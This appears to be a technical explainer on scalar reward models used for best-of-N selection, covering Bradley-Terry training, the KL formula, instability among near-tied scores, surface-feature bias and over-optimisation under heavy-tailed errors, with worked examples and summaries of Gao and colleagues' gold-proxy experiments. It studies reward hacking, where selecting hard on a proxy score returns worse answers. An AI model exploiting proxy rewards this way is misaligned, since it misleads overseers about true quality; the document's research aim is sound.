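# Robustness and stability problems of scalar reward models used for best-of-N selection

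## How a reward model picks one answer out of N

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get a better answer from a language model without further training. The language model writes N responses to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A reward model is a model trained to judge how good a response to a prompt is. The most common kind, a scalar reward model, scores each response on its own and outputs a single number.

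Reward models became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT. RLHF trains a language model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. Best-of-N uses the same kind of reward model but does not change the language model.

A reward model gives each response a proxy score, which stands in for the true reward. The true reward is the quality that selection is meant to raise, such as correctness or human preference, and the proxy score can differ from it. Rewording a response or retraining the reward model may change which response wins, and a larger N can turn up responses whose high scores are mostly error. Researchers disagree about how often these problems do harm and whether other kinds of reward model do better.

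### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually build a scalar reward model out of an ordinary language model. A language model turns the text it receives into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next word. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual conversion, in which a small linear layer with one output (a "head") produces the score from the list of numbers at the end of the response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, write the score as

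r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, φ(x, y) is the list of numbers that the network computes from both, and η is a list of weights of the same length. In LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries. The weighted sum combines everything the network has computed about accuracy, tone, length and layout into one number.

Reward models learn from comparisons because no supply of correct scores exists and people find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one on a consistent scale. Each training example contains a prompt, the response an annotator chose, and the response the annotator rejected. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs to train on.

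The link between pairs and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator will choose one response over another as

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Training adjusts the weights of the whole network, including the head, to minimise the average loss.

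The usual check on a reward model is rank accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the right order. The InstructGPT team split its labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Rank accuracy was 72.4 per cent for the labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6 per cent for those held out. The model therefore put more than a quarter of pairs in the wrong order, but the labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so some of these errors reflect disagreement between people.

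The Bradley–Terry loss contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Add a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x, and it cancels:

(r_chosen + C(x)) − (r_rejected + C(x)) = r_chosen − r_rejected

Scores of 1.3 and 0.9 therefore produce the same loss as scores of 101.3 and 100.9, so a score of 1.3 has no fixed meaning on its own. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't change which response best-of-N picks with one reward model, because all N responses answer the same prompt and the constant shifts their scores equally.

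The constant added to a reward model's scores does matter when someone combines several models. If each model has its own constant, the lowest or median score does not measure the quality of the response. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The InstructGPT team used a simpler correction, shifting all scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. A single shift sets the overall level but does not remove any differences between prompts.

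### The selection rule and its uses

Best-of-N selection samples N responses y₁, …, y_N independently from the language model for prompt x. From this candidate pool, it returns the y_k with the highest score r(x, y_k). Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10.

The simplest use of best-of-N selection is at inference, when the developer spends extra compute to generate N responses instead of one while a user waits for an answer. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products.

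Developers also use the rule to filter training data, a procedure called rejection sampling. They generate a batch of responses to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in successful implementations, according to Lambert), keep the ones with the highest scores, and fine-tune the language model on those. Some keep the best response to each prompt, while others keep the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four responses to each, taking the five highest scores overall selects two responses to one prompt and none to another. Comparing scores across prompts is a problem because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, so a score of 0.7 on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean a better response than 0.6 on another.

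Best-of-N selection can also be used to build new preference pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe two common methods in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. Both label the best of N responses as chosen. One labels a random response from the rest as rejected, and the other uses the worst response. A human annotator, a language model or a reward model can make the selection. When a reward model makes it, its mistakes become labels in the next round of training, whereas a bad pick at inference affects only one reply.

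### How far selection moves the output

Choosing the top scorer changes which responses come out, and researchers measure the size of that change with the KL divergence. This is a number, in units called nats, for how far the distribution of selected responses lies from the distribution of the language model's ordinary output. For best-of-N the literature has long used the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

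with the natural logarithm. The derivation is brief. Give every response the language model could write a percentile u between 0 and 1, according to its proxy score. A single random sample is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The highest of N samples lands below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the density of the winner at u is N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over winning responses, and the average comes to log N − (N − 1)/N.

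The formula gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16, and about 5.9 for N = 1,000. Once N is large, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) went up to N = 12,500, or roughly 8.4 nats, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Generating and scoring that many responses for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 processors.

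*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the formula is an upper bound, not an equality. Its counterexample is a model with only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. However many samples one draws, selection can at most return the better output every time, a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats. At N = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats.

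The derivation above in effect assumes that the N samples are all different, so repeated samples make the formula inaccurate. Beirami and colleagues prove that it overshoots by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the single most likely response. If that probability is one in a million, the overshoot is below 0.0005 nats at N = 16, but the bound rises to about 2 nats at N = 1,000. The formula is therefore reliable for long free-form responses and moderate N, and less reliable for prompts with a few short, likely answers.

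The formula also does not depend on the quality of the reward model. A scorer that assigned an arbitrary fixed number to each possible response would move the output just as far. The win rate, the share of prompts on which the selected response outscores a fresh sample, has the same limitation. Beirami and colleagues show that it cannot exceed N/(N + 1), which is 80 per cent at N = 4 and 94 per cent at N = 16, but it is calculated with scores from the same reward model that selected the response.

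### A worked example with three different failures

Suppose a language model writes four responses to the prompt "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" The correct answer is 2 hours 25 minutes, and a perfect judge could grade each response out of ten. The figures in this example are invented.

| Response | True quality | Proxy score | Proxy score after retraining |
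|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, with clear working | 9 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| B: correct, with one step unexplained | 7 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| C: wrong, but long, courteous and neatly laid out | 2 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| D: correct, a bare "2 h 25 min" | 6 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Best-of-4 correctly returns A. But A leads B by only 0.04, which in the Bradley–Terry formula is a 51 per cent chance that an annotator would choose A. If the developer retrains the reward model on the same data with a different random seed, the scores move by a few hundredths and B wins. This is a failure of **stability**, because a change that should not matter has changed the selected response. Here the new response is two points lower in quality. If A and B had been equally good, the switch would not have reduced quality, so the number of changed winners does not measure how many answers got worse.

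Reward models with similar accuracy often pick different answers. For each model size, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each on the same preference data. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same rank accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best-of-16 response more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant dialogues.

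Between C and D, the wrong answer outscores the right one by half a point, and the gap is about as wide after retraining. The ranking is therefore stable but incorrect. This is a failure of **robustness**, which means ranking responses correctly under changes to the input that do not alter which is better. Courteous wording and layout have raised the wrong answer's score without correcting its journey time. The error does not affect the selection from this pool, because A and B outscore both. If the pool held only C and D (N = 2), the user would get the wrong answer. The error could also change which answer wins in the full pool. Adding headings and a courteous opening to B, without changing its content, might raise its score to 1.60, well above A's.

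The training data make this kind of error easy to learn. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair of responses to the question of who the South African president is, taken from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The rejected response is just "Jacob Zuma", a former president. The preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. It is correct, but it is also longer and more hedged, and the label does not record which of these qualities led to the preference. If features like length and hedging accompany the chosen response often enough, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding them. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that these surface cues do predict the chosen response in the training distribution. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the loss is an average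 over the whole dataset, so a feature such as high detail or a polite tone can gain weight on all prompts, including those where it is irrelevant.

The remaining failure requires a fifth response, E, which is not in the pool of four. E gives a wrong time and repeatedly claims that the result has passed a check. Because of a quirk in the reward model, it scores 3.0, higher than anything else the language model writes, although its true quality is 1. The language model produces E once in 500 samples.

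The chance that E appears among the N responses is 0.8 per cent at N = 4, about 3 per cent at N = 16 and 86 per cent at N = 1,000, and E wins whenever it appears. If a response like A wins in all other cases, increasing N from 4 to 1,000 raises the average proxy score of the selected response from about 1.3 to 2.8 but lowers its average true quality from about 8.9 to 2.1. This is **over-optimisation**, which means selecting so hard on the proxy score that true quality falls while the proxy score still rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) was the first study to measure it systematically.

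E's score may well come from a surface feature, just as C's does. But C is an ordinary response that any small pool might contain, whereas E causes harm only because sampling with a large N reaches the score tail, the small fraction of responses with the highest scores. A reward model could rank nearly all pairs of ordinary responses correctly and still fail in the tail. It could also make many mistakes among middling responses and none at the top.

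### Other kinds of reward model

A pairwise reward model takes two responses as input and outputs which is better. Choosing among N responses therefore requires a scheme for comparing pairs. The model's output can also depend on which response comes first, which researchers call position bias.

A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgement as text, often after writing out its reasoning. It can grade one response or compare two, so a reward model can be both generative and pairwise.

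*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) also sorts reward models by how much of a response each score covers, which matters for mathematics and other problems with a checkable answer. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a whole solution is correct, and it is trained on solutions labeled right or wrong. A process reward model scores every step of the reasoning, so a developer using it for best-of-N must choose how to merge the step scores into one number, for instance by taking their average or minimum.

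## What theory says about picking the highest score

The simplest model of an imperfect scorer adds random error to the true reward:

S = R + ε

Suppose the proxy score S is the true reward R plus an error ε, where R and ε are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Independence means the reward model is no more likely to overrate a bad response than a good one. The proxy score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so at N = 16 the winner's expected proxy score is 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

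True reward and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is true reward. The highest-scoring response therefore has an expected true reward of 1.25. With a perfect scorer, the expected true reward would be 1.77 from the same 16 responses, and six responses would be enough to exceed 1.25.

| N | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true reward | True reward with a perfect scorer |
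|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Picking the highest score favours responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, so the winning response's score overstates its true reward. A larger pool contains more of these responses, and the gap widens from 0.73 at N = 4 to 2.29 at N = 1,000. The winner's true reward still rises with N, because a higher score always means a higher expected true reward.

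With larger errors, the winner's expected true reward still rises with N, but more slowly. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of each score is true reward on average, and the winner at N = 16 has an expected true reward of 0.56. Because noise of this kind never makes a larger N harmful, over-optimisation must come from errors with a different pattern.

### Only the ranking matters

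Give each response a quantile u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score, as in the derivation of the KL formula. A response at u = 0.99 outscores 99 per cent of what the language model writes for that prompt. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u, and let V(N) be the expected true reward of the best-of-N winner. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that

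V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

They credit the approach to Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who derived it in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

A response at quantile u has the highest score if the other N − 1 responses all score below it, which has probability u^(N−1). Averaging Q(u) · u^(N−1) over all values of u therefore gives one response's contribution to the expected reward of the selected response. All N responses contribute equally, so the total is N times this average. The proof requires independent samples, no tied scores and a bounded Q.

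Like the selection rule, the formula depends on the order of the scores but not their size. N affects only the weight N · u^(N−1), which shifts towards u = 1 as N grows. Half of all winners lie above the 96th percentile at N = 16, roughly the 99th at N = 64, and the 99.7th at N = 256.

Gui and colleagues also work out what one more sample adds:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra sample changes the outcome only if it outscores the current best. The expected true reward then changes by the difference in Q between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. The factor u^N · (1 − u) is the probability that all N existing responses fall below quantile u and the new one lands above it. Because this probability is never negative, extra samples can reduce V only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that responses with higher scores are worse on average than responses with slightly lower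 ones.

The factor is largest at u = N/(N+1), which is about the 94th percentile for N = 16 and the 99.9th for N = 1,000. The quantile at which Q turns down therefore determines which values of N are affected. A small dip may do no damage, because V averages over a range of quantiles. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls through the highest quantiles, V also has a single peak. A developer can then increase N until another sample stops helping, because no later sample will help either. This rule can fail for an average over many prompts, because easy prompts may peak early and hard ones late, which gives the average curve several peaks.

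### One flawed response in a hundred

Response E in the train example was rare and flawed, but it was selected whenever it appeared. Suppose that 1 per cent of a language model's responses are worthless but outscore all the others. The chance that a pool of N responses contains at least one of them, and that best-of-N therefore selects a worthless response, is 1 − 0.99^N. This is 15 per cent at N = 16, 47 per cent at N = 64 and 92 per cent at N = 256.

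The effect on V depends on the other responses. In one simple case, their true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reward model ranks them perfectly, and the flawed responses have a true reward of 0. Q then rises linearly to 1 at the 99th percentile and drops to 0 above it. For this Q, the quantile formula gives V(N) = 0.99^N · N/(N+1).

| N | Chance of a flawed response in the pool | Winner's true reward | True reward with a perfect scorer |
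|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

V peaks at 0.82 when N is 9 or 10, and it drops below the value of a random pick once N passes 68. At the peak, fewer than one pool in ten contains a flawed response. But the best of ten ordinary responses is already close to the maximum, so further samples add more risk than quality.

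Gui and colleagues prove that no flaw of this size can do more damage. If two curves Q agree everywhere except in the top share δ of scores, the resulting values of V(N) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of the true reward. This holds for any pattern of errors, as long as the true reward is bounded. A flaw in the top 1 per cent therefore has little effect at N = 4 and almost its full effect at N = 256.

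By the same bound, a flaw that affects one response in 10,000 changes the results at N = 64 by less than 1 per cent of the reward's range. A developer whose tests show steady improvement up to N = 64 therefore cannot rule out a collapse at N = 10,000.

### How quickly large errors become rare

That example includes flawed responses by assumption. Gui and colleagues also work out when independent errors, as in S = R + ε, produce a downturn without that assumption. Whether they do depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

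Suppose half of all responses to a task are correct (R = 1) and half are wrong (R = 0). A response with score s is then either correct with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The odds that it is correct are therefore p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the probability density of the errors. The table gives the resulting probability that the response is correct for three common error distributions, each at unit scale.

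| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

With normal errors, each extra unit of error is less likely than the last by a growing factor, so a very high score is almost impossible unless the answer is correct. With Laplace errors, the density falls by the same factor with every unit, about 2.7 here, so the odds that the answer is correct stay at 2.7 to 1 for every score of 1 or more. The Student-t distribution has a heavy tail. An error of 30 is nearly as likely as an error of 29, so a score of 30 carries almost no information about whether the answer is correct.

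Gui and colleagues prove the general version for any bounded true reward. With normal errors, V keeps improving towards the best possible reward. With Laplace errors of scale b, it levels off at

E[R · e^(R/b)] / E[e^(R/b)]

which lies between the average reward and the best one. With heavy-tailed errors, V eventually returns to the average reward, as if the developer had picked a response at random. If any value of N beats a random pick, there must then be a finite best N. For Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom and half the answers correct, the best N is 11. It is 5 with one degree of freedom, where the tail is heavier, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes these values.

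These effects set in at very different speeds. With Laplace errors, the plateau arrives quickly, and samples beyond it don't help. With normal errors, the gains never stop, but further gains take many more samples because the share of wrong answers falls more slowly than any power of N. With 3 degrees of freedom, the advantage over a random pick eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many samples. V approaches the average from above, so heavy-tailed independent errors cancel the benefit of selection without making the winner worse than a random response.

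Gui and colleagues checked these predictions by simulation, drawing 20,000 candidate pools for each setting and increasing N up to 512. They varied the correlation between proxy score and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 and used true rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. With normal errors, V was still rising at N = 512 in every setting. Student-t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom made V fall at every correlation.

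A better reward model delayed the fall and made it smaller but did not prevent it. For the heaviest tail, with 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30. With 30 degrees of freedom, V was still rising at the end of the simulation, although the theory implies it must eventually return to the average.

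If a reward model's errors are normal on nearly all responses but heavy-tailed on a few, those few eventually supply all the highest scores as N grows, and V returns to the average. Making heavy-tailed errors rarer only delays this. Halving their share doubles the range of N over which a developer can be sure not to notice them.

Heavy-tailed errors in a reward model also matter when a developer trains a language model against it instead of using it to select responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that penalising KL divergence does not protect RLHF from these errors.

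If the share of responses with a proxy score above t is 1/t², one response in a trillion scores above a million. Those responses average about two million, so a language model that moves a thousandth of its output onto them raises its average proxy score by about 2,000. The KL divergence is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or 0.03 nats, which is less than a twentieth of the 0.64 nats for best-of-4. True reward barely changes, because 99.9 per cent of the output stays the same. This would not work with normal errors, because the KL divergence needed to reach a score grows roughly with the square of the score.

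Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a score of a million has no more effect than any other top score. Heavy tails still affect selection because they let errors determine which responses rank highest. In both cases, a small KL divergence is not evidence that the proxy score still tracks quality.

The results for the three kinds of error depend on the assumption that true reward is bounded. This assumption is natural for right-or-wrong answers but less obvious for qualities such as how good an essay is. If true reward has no upper limit, an extreme score may come from an extremely good response rather than a large error, depending on how the tail of the true reward compares with the tail of the errors. In the simulations, V fell in 24 of 54 settings with evenly spread rewards and in 17 of 54 with normally distributed ones.

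The limits are also idealised, because a language model with a maximum response length can write only a finite number of responses, so its scores cannot have an infinitely long tail. As N grows without limit, best-of-N returns the highest-scoring response the model can write, whatever its quality. The results for different tails are therefore best read as trends over the range of N that people use.

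### Errors that are largest on bad responses

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is harder to defend. Surface features such as length can mislead a reward model, and these features may be correlated with quality.

Suppose again that half of all responses are correct. The reward model's scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct responses, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. The model scores a correct response above a wrong one 67 per cent of the time.

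At a score of 2, two thirds of responses are correct. The share falls to 45 per cent at a score of 3, 14 per cent at 4 and under 2 per cent at 5. Responses scoring above 3 make up the top 4.5 per cent, and only a quarter of them are correct. The highest-scoring response comes from this group about half the time at N = 16 and 95 per cent of the time at N = 64. Best-of-64 is therefore much worse than a random pick, even though every error in the example is normally distributed.

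Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors are normal and their size depends on the true reward, the winner's true reward converges, as N grows, to the level at which the errors vary most. If that level is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than picking at random. Extreme scores come mainly from responses at the reward level with the widest spread, because a difference in spread eventually outweighs any difference in average score as scores become more extreme.

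Errors that depend on response quality can help or harm selection, depending on which responses have the largest errors. In simulations with the largest errors on the worst responses, V fell by N = 512 in four of six settings. At a correlation of 0.5 between proxy score and true reward, V peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 1.94. Since V could not exceed 1.73, it ended below the average of 0. At a correlation of 0.8, the reward model had a rank accuracy of 83 per cent, but V still peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.60. When the errors were largest on the best responses instead, V was highest at N = 512 in all six settings.

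For right-or-wrong answers, a simpler condition covers all these cases without any assumption about the errors. The odds that a response with score s is correct equal the overall odds times the ratio of s's frequency among correct responses to its frequency among wrong ones. If this ratio stays below 1 at the top of the score range, best-of-N with a large enough N is worse than a random pick. Developers can estimate the ratio from graded answers. Gui and colleagues did so for the top eighth of scores and found that wrong answers were over-represented only in a code-generation task.

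### Near-ties at the top

V describes the average quality of the winner but does not measure how easily the winner changes. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on steering a language model by scoring possible continuations, proves that if each score can be off by more than half the gap between the top two, some combination of errors changes the winner.

In the train example, response A scored 1.30 and response B scored 1.26, so half the gap is 0.02. If the error in each score is smaller than 0.02, A still scores higher. But lowering A by 0.021 and raising B by 0.021 gives 1.279 and 1.281, so B is selected.

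The theorem describes the worst case, in which the errors push the top two scores in opposite directions. Random errors reverse the order less often. If retraining shifts each score by an independent normal amount with a standard deviation of 0.03, B overtakes A about 17 per cent of the time. Some pools also contain several near-ties, so more responses could overtake the top one. This helps explain why the equally accurate reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained so often ranked different responses first.

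The gap between the top two scores also depends on N. For scores with a standard normal distribution, it averages 0.73 at N = 4, 0.48 at N = 16 and 0.36 at N = 100, so errors of a given size change the winner more easily in larger pools. Heavy-tailed scores show the opposite pattern, because the highest score is often far above the next. A response with a huge positive error can then win by such a wide margin that small changes in the scores don't change the winner, so this kind of stability is not evidence that the winner is good.

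A common alternative to taking the maximum is softmax selection, which picks each response with a probability proportional to e^(score/T). The temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. With T = 0.1 and only A and B in the pool, the change in scores lowers A's chance of being picked from 60 per cent to 49.5 per cent under softmax, compared with a drop from 100 per cent to 0 when taking the maximum.

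For softmax on raw scores, errors of at most ε can shift no more than ε/(2T) of the total probability, whatever the size of the pool. Here that limit is 10.5 percentage points. But softmax sometimes picks a response that the reward model correctly ranks lower. Reducing T makes this less common but brings the instability back. At T = 0.01, the same change lowers A's probability from 98 to 45 per cent.

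Karmakar and colleagues prove a similar bound for a more elaborate rule. They compare every response with every other, divide each difference in score by a measure of uncertainty, and add up the results to give each response a rating. They then apply softmax to the ratings. Their bound on how much probability can shift is proportional to (N − 1)/T, so it weakens as the pool grows. With a logistic comparison function, T = 1 and an uncertainty of 1, errors of 0.021 can move at most 16 percentage points of probability at N = 16. At N = 256 the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer limits the shift.

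The theorem compares a softmax rule on pairwise ratings with a hard maximum on scores, though they present it as evidence that pairwise ratings are more stable than taking the maximum score. Softmax on raw scores is stable in the same sense. If the developer returned the response with the highest pairwise rating, a small error could still change the winner whenever the top two were nearly tied.

### Perfect and imperfect rankers

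The quantile formula suggests that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly to do well at best-of-N. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the extreme case, that a reward model which orders every pair of responses correctly is optimal for best-of-N at every value of N. The response with the highest proxy score in any pool then also has the highest true reward, so no other reward model could pick a better one from that pool.

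This proof does not depend on the size of the scores. Size matters a great deal in RLHF, because a reward model that gives nearly equal scores to likely responses makes training very slow, even if it ranks them all correctly. Razin and colleagues built such a model by compressing the differences between true rewards while keeping their order. It was a poor training signal, but it would choose the same best-of-N winners as the true reward. However, compressed scores leave small gaps between the top responses, so an error of a given size would change the winner more easily.

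A reward model with high but imperfect rank accuracy has no comparable guarantee. At N = 2 the pool is a random pair, so rank accuracy is exactly the chance of returning the better response. A larger pool of N responses contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If the reward model misorders 2 per cent of random pairs, it will misorder an average of 0.12 pairs per pool at N = 4 and 0.56 at N = 8. At least 88 per cent of pools of four and 44 per cent of pools of eight must therefore contain no misordered pairs. At N = 11 the average passes 1, so pools without misordered pairs are no longer guaranteed. With a rank accuracy of 72 per cent, close to InstructGPT's, the average passes 1 at N = 4.

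In the earlier example of flawed responses, the reward model misorders a pair only when exactly one of the two responses is flawed, which happens in about 2 per cent of random pairs. Its rank accuracy is therefore 98 per cent, yet the winner's average true reward at N = 256 is 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Few random pairs include a response from the top 1 per cent of scores, so mistakes there barely affect rank accuracy, but nearly every winner at N = 256 comes from that top 1 per cent.

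Rank accuracy is still informative. Gui and colleagues found that, on real answers, it predicted where limiting N would help about as well as a measure of the score tail did. But the test pairs must resemble the pairs in the pool. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different data mixtures and tested each on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and on pairs from the language model they were going to train. Another reward model supplied the true reward.

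The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs ordered 76 per cent of that dataset's pairs correctly but only 59 per cent of the language model's own. The one trained only on the language model's responses ordered 63 per cent of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly and 66 per cent of the language model's own. A developer who relied on the public dataset to compare them would choose the first, although the second is more accurate on the kind of responses ranked in best-of-N.

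## Experiments in which the true reward is known

To test whether a larger N does harm, researchers need to know the true reward of many responses. For open-ended requests, only people can supply it, and a large test would need millions of their judgements. Researchers therefore simulate the problem, using a large reward model in place of people.

In these experiments, researchers treat the score of a large reward model, called the gold model, as the true reward. A language model writes pairs of responses, and the gold model labels the better one in each pair. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels. The proxy then picks the best of N new responses, and the gold model scores the pick. Over-optimisation appears as a gold score that falls as N increases.

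One large pool of responses per prompt is enough to trace the curve for every smaller N. Suppose the pool holds S responses, sorted by proxy score from lowest to highest. Best-of-N selects the response at position i from a random subset of size N if the subset contains that response and the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. The fraction of subsets where this happens is C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(S, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

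In the train example, the proxy ranks D, C, B and A from lowest to highest, and their true qualities are 6, 2, 7 and 9 respectively. A is selected from three of the six possible pairs, B from two and C from one, so the expected true quality at N = 2 is (3 × 9 + 2 × 7 + 1 × 2)/6, or about 7.2. For the same pool, it is 6.0 at N = 1, 8.5 at N = 3 and 9.0 at N = 4.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

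*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, introduced this design in 2022. Their gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters generated the responses. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team held out 10 per cent of them for testing. The response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred, so the labels contained no noise.

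Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural choice because a perfect scorer gives almost a straight line on that scale. With normally distributed rewards, its winner gains about 1.3 standard deviations for each unit of d. For the imperfect proxies, the gain over a random response followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

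The coefficient α is the initial slope, and β controls how quickly the gains erode. If β were zero, the gold score would rise in a straight line, but less steeply than with a perfect scorer. Independent normal errors have roughly this effect. The β term causes the gold score to fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of that fall to responses unlike the proxy's training data, on which the proxy's scores track quality less well.

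The slope of the curve at distance d is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α/(2β)

where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β, which takes four times the KL divergence. Beyond that point, best-of-N does worse than a random pick.

In a hypothetical example, a weak proxy has α = 0.8 and β = 0.25, and a strong one has α = 1.0 and β = 0.20. The true reward peaks at d = 1.6 (N = 34) with the weak proxy and at d = 2.5 (N of about 1,400) with the strong one.

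| N | d = √KL | Gold gain, weak proxy | Gold gain, strong proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 34 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.47 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.03 | 1.16 |

The peak is broad when measured in samples, because N grows exponentially with KL. The weak proxy gives at least three quarters of its peak gain between N = 4 and N = 860. For the strong proxy, that range is from 12 to about 3.5 million. A developer who used the strong proxy and stopped at N = 100 would see only improvement and would miss little further gain.

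Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying several, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. But they chose it using data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted gold scores well up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. That matters in practice because a developer without an outside measure of quality can see only the proxy score.

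The curve averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, the winner was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 it was an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The proxy score rose from 0.23 for the sponge to 0.90 for the tornado and 0.95 for the pothole.

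Larger proxies were more robust. With the training data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters grew. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. The larger model's responses gained less from selection because they were better to begin with.

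Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although α and β showed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The average loss was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons, barely below the 0.693 expected by chance, and 0.655 after 8,000. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, so more training was no substitute for new comparisons.

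Gao and colleagues also trained language models against the same proxies with reinforcement learning. The gold score again rose and then fell, but at much larger KL divergences than with best-of-N, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method can't be assumed to be safe for the other.

### Tests with other and newer models

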